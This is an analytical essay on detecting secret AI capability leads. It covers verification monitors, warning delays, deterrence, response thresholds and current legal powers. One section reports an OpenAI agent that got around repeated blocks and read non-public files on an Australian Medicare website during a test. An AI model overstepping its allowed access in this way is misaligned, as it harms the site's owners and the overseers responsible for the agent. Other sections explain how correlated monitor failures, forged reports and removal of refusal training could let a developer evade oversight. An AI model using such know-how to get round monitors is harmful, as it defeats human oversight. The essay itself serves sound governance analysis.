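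A chip's own security features would give the clearest view of what it is computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security rating in 2020. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies. Engineers can't repair most flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

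Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because their designers can put security ahead of speed and fit them to existing chips. The owner also needs assurance that the devices aren't spying and can't be used for sabotage. To keep the margin of error small, the observer might need one device per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Questioning staff can reveal a secret project, though this works best for large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. With only three people, it would be 3%. The true chance for a large group could be much lower, because a company would choose people for a secret project based on their loyalty.

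Physical sensors may also miss small groups. Baker and colleagues warn that uses smaller than those their layers were designed for could fall within the sensors' margins of error. Three executives' use of a secret model that needs only seven chips would be far below that scale. Chip security and network taps might detect such use if inspectors could track every copy of the model, but neither layer is ready.

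Baker and colleagues consider a rule closely related to the problem of a secret lead, in which states might agree to share access to their best models. An inspector would then have to check that the shared model outperforms the developer's others, which would require knowing about every model the developer has. Without such a rule, a company may never have claimed that its public model is its best, so inspectors would have no such claim to check. A published account of how the company uses its compute would at least give them a declaration to check.

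Researchers disagree about how soon technical verification could work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors could verify the amount of compute and its division between training and inference now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verification in data centres could become possible within a few years of serious effort. The scheme it describes would need specialised monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research.

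Part of the disagreement is about how much security and access to assume. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets an approved program use data without exposing it, already works on recent Nvidia chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it adequate for limited, low-sensitivity calculations, but expects that building a system for highly sensitive ones will take a few years of intense work. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic, but a cooperative company is an easier test than one trying to cheat.

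Physical inspections need less new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. Giving inspectors more access can often replace a technical mechanism that doesn't exist yet. A government could send inspectors to a domestic company if it had the legal power, but it would need another state's consent to send them to data centres in that state.

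### When two monitors fail together

Suppose a developer can evade each of two monitors 30% of the time. If the monitors fail independently, the developer evades both 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If whatever defeats one monitor always defeats the other, the developer evades both 30% of the time, so the second monitor doesn't improve detection.

Most real pairs would be somewhere in between. Suppose a single weakness, such as a stolen signing key that both monitors rely on, defeats both in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, they fail independently at a rate of 12.5%, which keeps each monitor's overall failure rate at 30%. The developer then evades both in

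0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 21%

of cases. Adding four more monitors that rely on the same key wouldn't bring the figure below 20%. If six monitors were fully independent, it would be less than 0.1%.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants would all fail if only a few loyal people knew about the model. Network taps and physical sensors may send their data to the same secure computers, so an intruder there could falsify the results of both. The six layers may therefore protect against only three or four kinds of failure.

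Some combinations of layers could catch evasion more often than independent layers would. Baker and colleagues point out that changing a chip's design or tampering with its security requires people, any of whom might talk. Every attempt to defeat the chip's security would then make a whistleblower more likely, so the developer would evade both layers less often than the 9% expected if the layers were independent.

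Extra monitors help only if they cover the place where the developer hides its work. Suppose inspectors would detect 95% of secret projects in known data centres but only 40% of those in hidden ones. A developer free to choose would use a hidden site, so the real detection rate would be about 40%. Hidden sites have disadvantages for a company with a large known fleet, but it could instead use any gap in monitoring within that fleet, such as a group of chips without sensors.

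How much independent evidence an observer needs depends on how it will be used. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to prove a violation. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* would instead base an early-warning system mainly on it, since a warning only has to justify a closer look. That standard suits the search for a secret lead, which may not break any rule. But a low threshold for warnings doesn't solve forgery, because successful forgery triggers no warning.

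### When the watched party has the better AI

Scher and Thiergart list threats from highly capable AI among the core difficulties of verification, and ask whether such systems would make verification mechanisms ineffective. The problem is particularly serious for monitors meant to detect a lead in AI capability. Most monitors depend on software, and a developer with a secret model as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could search for weaknesses in the monitor before the observer had a comparable model to find and repair them.

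The chance of successful forgery may therefore increase with the size of the lead, which would make monitoring least informative about the leads that matter most. Suppose that a developer with a small lead can forge a normal report 20% of the time, and one with a large lead 80% of the time. If each lead has a 10% probability beforehand, a normal report lowers the probability of the small lead to 3.2%, but that of the large lead only to 8.8%.

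Highly capable AI would also weaken the layers that depend on people, because automation leaves fewer staff who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues note that companies may still need managers and people to build and maintain data centres. They also suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart think that, after a few years of research, it would probably be feasible to make current models refuse to break international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult for much more capable models. A developer could also remove this refusal behaviour, though the people who removed it would know.

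AI could help the observer too. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI might make it easier to prove mathematically that simple monitoring software has no flaws. AI auditors could also examine confidential records and then have their memory erased, unlike human inspectors. But an observer would probably have to use public models, while the developer could use its secret one. Both sides would also need to trust the auditor, which the watched company may have built.

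Monitors are therefore better when they expose little software to attack. An AI system has fewer ways to attack a sealed power meter with no internet connection than a program running on the developer's own computers. A better model also can't remove the heat from a data centre or bring back chips that an inspector has found missing, though it might help its owner invent a convincing explanation for either.

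## Whether a warning would come in time to act

An accurate warning is useless if it arrives after others have lost the chance to reverse the lead. It is early enough only if

t_signal + t_confirm + t_decide + t_act < T

A warning comes in time only if four delays add up to less than T, the time from the start of the lead to the point where nobody can undo it. The delays are the time it takes to notice a sign of the lead, to check the sign, to choose a response, and for the response to work. Using a sensor that reads a chip every second helps little if officials then spend six months debating the response.

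### Eight months before anyone acts

Suppose a developer begins to pull ahead the day after it files a quarterly report. The next report comes three months later. An auditor needs two months to verify it, and a government needs three more to decide what to do, so any action would come at least eight months after the developer began to pull ahead.

Analysts often measure AI progress by the length of task a system can handle, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do it. If that length doubles every four months, roughly the rate that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, it will quadruple in the eight months the government takes to decide. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives slower doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. At those rates, task length would grow to 2.2 and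 3 times its starting value, respectively, over the same period.

These figures measure growth in capability, but a developer's lead depends on how much faster it improves than its rivals. If one developer's capability doubles every three months and its rivals' doubles every four, then over eight months its capability grows 6.3-fold and theirs grows fourfold, so its capability relative to theirs rises by 59%.

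The table shows how the total changes under different arrangements. The last column assumes that the deadline for a decision is equally likely to fall at any point between 4 and 16 months after the lead begins. That range is invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| Arrangement | Months to the next report | To confirm | To decide | Total | Growth in task length | Chance of deciding in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
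| Annual report | 12 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 19-fold | 0% |
| Quarterly report | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4-fold | 67% |
| Report every two weeks | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 2.6-fold | 88% |
| Report every two weeks, with the response agreed in advance | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.7-fold | 100% |

Agreeing on the response in advance saves as much time as moving from quarterly to fortnightly reports, and it requires no new sensors. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* supports both changes. It warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommends tracking several indicators in real time.

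The deadline for acting matters as much as the delays, and it depends on what the leader can do. A hostile owner of a model like Mythos Preview could have done serious damage before any of these arrangements produced a decision. A response can also come too late because the lead has already ended. On Anthropic's forecast for Mythos Preview, a government that took eight months to decide might do so just as rivals were catching up. Slow monitoring is therefore most useful against a developer that keeps renewing its lead.

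### An Australian portal and Anthropic's research

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It got around repeated blocks and read files that weren't public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, according to *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* in Tom's Hardware.

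Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages the government released in November. The breach fell on 19 June in Australian time, but the table uses 18 June, the date from which the 84 days are counted.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't yet recorded the breach | 18 June to 12 August, at the latest | 55 days |
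| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| The email waits in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| The news travels to the prime minister's office | 11 to 19 September | 7.5 days |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The agency checked the inbox once a day, and its security staff began to validate the report after the weekend. So the news took about 93 days to reach the prime minister's office, and for most of that time nobody outside OpenAI could have responded.

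A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Under a similar rule in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by 19 August, 22 days before it did, but the first 55 days would still have passed.

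The case involved a security breach, which was probably easier to learn about than a lead in capability would be. OpenAI looked for misbehaving agents and eventually reported what it found. A developer protecting a lead would have a reason never to disclose it.

Anthropic's figures show how much can change during such a delay. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so no outsider has confirmed the rise. An annual report based on the February figure would have left readers believing for another year that Claude led almost none of the work.

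RAND suggests that planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or if they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. If Anthropic's figure kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in February 2027. An observer who received the August figure immediately and needed five months to confirm it and decide would reach a decision in January, a month before that. If the figure took three months to reach the observer, the decision would come in April, two months after the figure passed 50%.

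Anthropic's measure of leading the work may be looser than RAND's measure of automating it, and it can't show that Anthropic is ahead without comparable figures from competitors. RAND considers developers best placed to track this automation and expects outsiders' inferences from indirect signals to be far less reliable. An early warning based on the indicator RAND considers most relevant to rapid gains would therefore depend on the developer's cooperation.

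### Deterrence between states

States might not need to respond quickly if no state dared to seek a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because a state that tries to dominate through AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

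The argument has three steps. First, a rival's vastly superior AI threatens a state's survival whether the rival controls the system or loses control of it, so the state won't wait to find out which happens. Second, the state has many ways to interfere, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Third, the rival has no practical way to protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the site remains vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

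Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that deterrence is the default but think states have to maintain it. They say states should explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into them.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. They could miss a real lead, for example because spies fail to notice a powerful new model design. They could also attack because they misread harmless activity. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is pulling ahead and sabotage its data centres, when China was only preparing a national cloud service.

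The article gives four reasons to expect such errors:

1. Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost considerably less than American ones.
2. A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and confirm it.
3. The work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States.
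4. Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its methods, so monitoring could itself escalate the conflict.

The uncertainty could also push both states towards attacking first. If each state believes the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, waiting for better evidence becomes dangerous.

The best answer to the first reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to get into companies' communications, where they could read about test results and research methods that satellites can't see, so they don't rely mainly on monitoring infrastructure. Deterrence also doesn't require certain detection, since a substantial risk of discovery may put a state off. Suppose a secret project has an independent 30% chance of discovery each quarter. Over two years, its chance of discovery is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A slow attempt to dominate, which involves thousands of people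 and a lot of construction, would therefore be a bad gamble.

For a project that needs only six months, the chance is 51%. The answer is weakest for a sudden lead based on an idea few people know, which is also when infrastructure gives the least warning.

It also does little to prevent attacks on innocent projects. AI Frontiers acknowledges that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, but neither article shows that states can do so reliably or quickly. A state that requires less evidence before it attacks makes its threat more credible, but it will also hit ordinary data centres more often. Covert sabotage is less destructive than a missile, but because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, a state that knows its rival practises sabotage might blame the rival for its own software bug.

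A government dealing with a company on its own territory has safer options. It can ask questions, send inspectors and go to court.

### How sure to be before acting

A government should respond to a possible lead when the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the harm it expects to cause. Suppose the probability of a real lead is p. A response prevents harm B if the lead is real and causes harm C if it isn't. The government should act if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

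p > C / (B + C)

The government can respond in steps, from measures that would do little harm up to shutting the developer down. It can take each step when its confidence is high enough. The next table uses invented numbers for the additional harm that each step would prevent or cause.

| Step | Extra harm prevented if the lead is real (B) | Extra harm caused if it isn't (C) | Confidence needed |
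|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry: officials ask the developer to explain the signal | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Inspection: auditors examine its chips and records | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Shared access: the developer lets other organisations use the model | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Halt: the developer stops training or using the model | 20 | 80 | 80% |

Because false alarms are common when secret leads are rare, most investigations should end at the first or second step. In the previous section's example, an alarm meant a 67% chance of a secret lead if the evidence was genuine, but only 29% if somebody had planted false evidence against a fifth of innocent companies. Under the figures in this table, a 67% chance would justify shared access, and a 29% chance would justify an inspection.

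The steps also help with the delays. Officials can send an inquiry the day they see a signal, while they are still confirming it. A short halt can preserve the option of a longer one. If a two-week pause did a tenth of the damage of a full halt and prevented half as much harm, officials would need 44% confidence to order it, compared with 80% for a full halt.

Shared access deals most directly with a concentration of capability, because it lets more people use the model. But it also gives more people access to a dangerous tool, so for a model that can design weapons, sharing might mean access for one other government and a few independent laboratories. Halting can move the lead to another developer. If a developer is four months ahead and stops for six months while its rivals continue, it restarts two months behind.

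Fist and colleagues propose a response between sharing and halting. A government would first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would offer it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparing to slow it but not starting yet.

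Setting the threshold in advance speeds up the decision and makes it harder for officials to adjust the standard because they like or dislike a company. But if developers know exactly where the threshold is, they may stay just below it or change how they count. Combining several imperfect indicators, as RAND advises, would make that harder.

### Powers that exist in December 2026

The US government can act quickly, as its June export-control order against Anthropic showed, but it has few rights to information. Officials knew about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic had released them. They couldn't have named a secret model in such an order unless someone had told them about it.

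An executive order signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported that the government had completed the scheme. Access is tied to a planned release, so a company that intends to keep a model to itself is not asked to submit it.

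The White House Accord of 29 September doesn't fill this gap. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and supervision by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. An auditor might discover a lead, but under the arrangement the article describes, the auditor would report to the company's board.

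Five days later, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no stated authority for the group and no role in enforcing the accord.

| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What an authority can see | What it can do about a secret model |
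|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | In effect, voluntary | Qualifying models shortly before release | Nothing, unless the developer cooperates |
| US export controls | Used against two models in June | Little about an undisclosed model | Bar foreign nationals from using it, once officials know it exists |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports | Seek fines for breaking the rules |
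| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Seek fines for breaking the rules |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP, documents, and access for evaluation | Restrict or withdraw models on the EU market |

The European Commission has the broadest of these powers. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the training threshold, which could provide a warning before release. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and a model that only the developer's staff use may fall outside it. The threshold is also based on training compute, so a developer whose lead comes from better methods could stay below it.

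Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would replace the Illinois, New York and California laws with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If that version passed, state officials who now receive reports might stop getting them.

The FRONTIER Act would come closer than any current US law to giving the government a view of internal models. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. The Act's strongest provision, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),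 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or internal use.

The Secretary could use this order only against "an imminent catastrophic risk". A company could be far ahead of its rivals without posing such a risk, or without anyone being able to prove that it poses one. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply even later, because it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents.

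The AI Incident Reporting Act fits the problem of a secret lead better in one respect, because it would require developers to report evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own, even if the model has harmed nobody. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders.

Congress has passed none of these bills. Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author hasn't yet agreed to the changes. On 19 November three members of Congress published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,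 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring consider the timing of any law uncertain under a Republican president.

If the capability gap opened this winter, the government's fastest way to act would therefore be through an inquiry, an export-control order or a voluntary agreement with the developer. A new law would probably take longer than the eight months in the example.

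### Seven inspections or three

Monitoring can fail before it starts if the watched party thinks inspectors will learn too much. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, explains the difficulty of monitoring AI using the early 1963 negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty the countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

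AI data centres may be harder to inspect than some weapons. The article describes research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but its equipment, like a fermenter, can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

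An inspector who checks whether a training run was too large might also learn where a country's computing bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of simple reports could reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments. The monitored state also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from reports the rival has kept.

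The proposed safeguard, which the article calls filterability, is that a monitoring system should separate the answer inspectors need from everything else and let the watched party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The network-based verification designs in the previous section have a similar aim, since their secure computer would release only an agreed answer. To detect a secret lead, that answer might be whether internal inference exceeds 40% of a company's compute. The article calls it conjecture whether such filtering would work against a hostile state.

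Filtering also conflicts with speed. A rival learns very little from one yes-or-no answer a quarter, but that schedule can delay the warning by three months. Daily answers remove that delay but let the rival track the timing of the company's work in detail. The two sides might agree to infrequent answers in normal times and more frequent ones after a suspicious result, though the rival would learn something from the change of schedule itself.

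The War on the Rocks proposal begins with an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would not limit capability, so both sides could continue to develop AI. It makes sense if each side fears surprise more than it values secrecy, but a state that expects its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join. Such an agreement might therefore work while the two sides are close, and it would be hardest to reach once one side had the lead that the other wanted to detect.

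In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect many of the other's nuclear tests from its own territory. A state has no comparable way to judge from a distance how good a rival's unreleased AI model is, so it depends more heavily on access or on spies.

### When the monitor becomes too powerful

A body that monitored every leading developer would know who was ahead, where their chips were and what their best models could do. Officials could use this knowledge to favour one company, punish another or help their own government's AI programme, and so contribute to the kind of concentration of power that the body was created to prevent.

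Some people already have this worry about the June executive order, even though it is voluntary. The order lets federal agencies see powerful models early and help choose which other organisations get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that such powers could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The article cites the government's supply-chain blacklisting of Anthropic, which the company had sued to overturn.

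Early access can itself be a small concentration of capability. For up to 30 days, the government and the developer might be the only ones with access to a model that nobody else can match. Testing a model doesn't require permission to use it in operations. But an agency could do a lot even in a month with a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so the rules would have to limit what testers do with it as well as how long they have it.

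Splitting up the monitor's powers would help. The article in War on the Rocks proposes a secretariat that both states govern jointly. It would receive only narrowly defined records, and the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences are. Neither government could quietly use the secretariat against the other, but either could block it. Blocking it would lengthen the decision stage, which already takes three of the eight months in the example.

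A domestic system could divide the work in a similar way. One body would collect the readings, another would decide whether to act, and a court would review any order to share or halt a model. To save time, the court could review an order after it took effect, provided the order expired unless a judge renewed it. The monitor could log every search its staff made, and an outside inspector could check the log for signs that staff had looked up a company for political or commercial reasons.

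Fist and colleagues make resistance to misuse one of their five tests for any new policy. They would avoid creating a regulator that officials could easily misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They also want policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A monitor that investigated only developers who published their figures would create such a disadvantage, because developers could most easily avoid suspicion by publishing nothing.

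Having more than one monitor reduces the danger that any one of them becomes too powerful. If states can add stricter rules to a federal minimum, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, a federal agency that protected a favoured company might still face questions from New York or California. Having several monitors also means more people hold sensitive data and developers have more reports to file. The monitors could share the raw readings and reach their own conclusions, but a forged reading would then mislead all of them.
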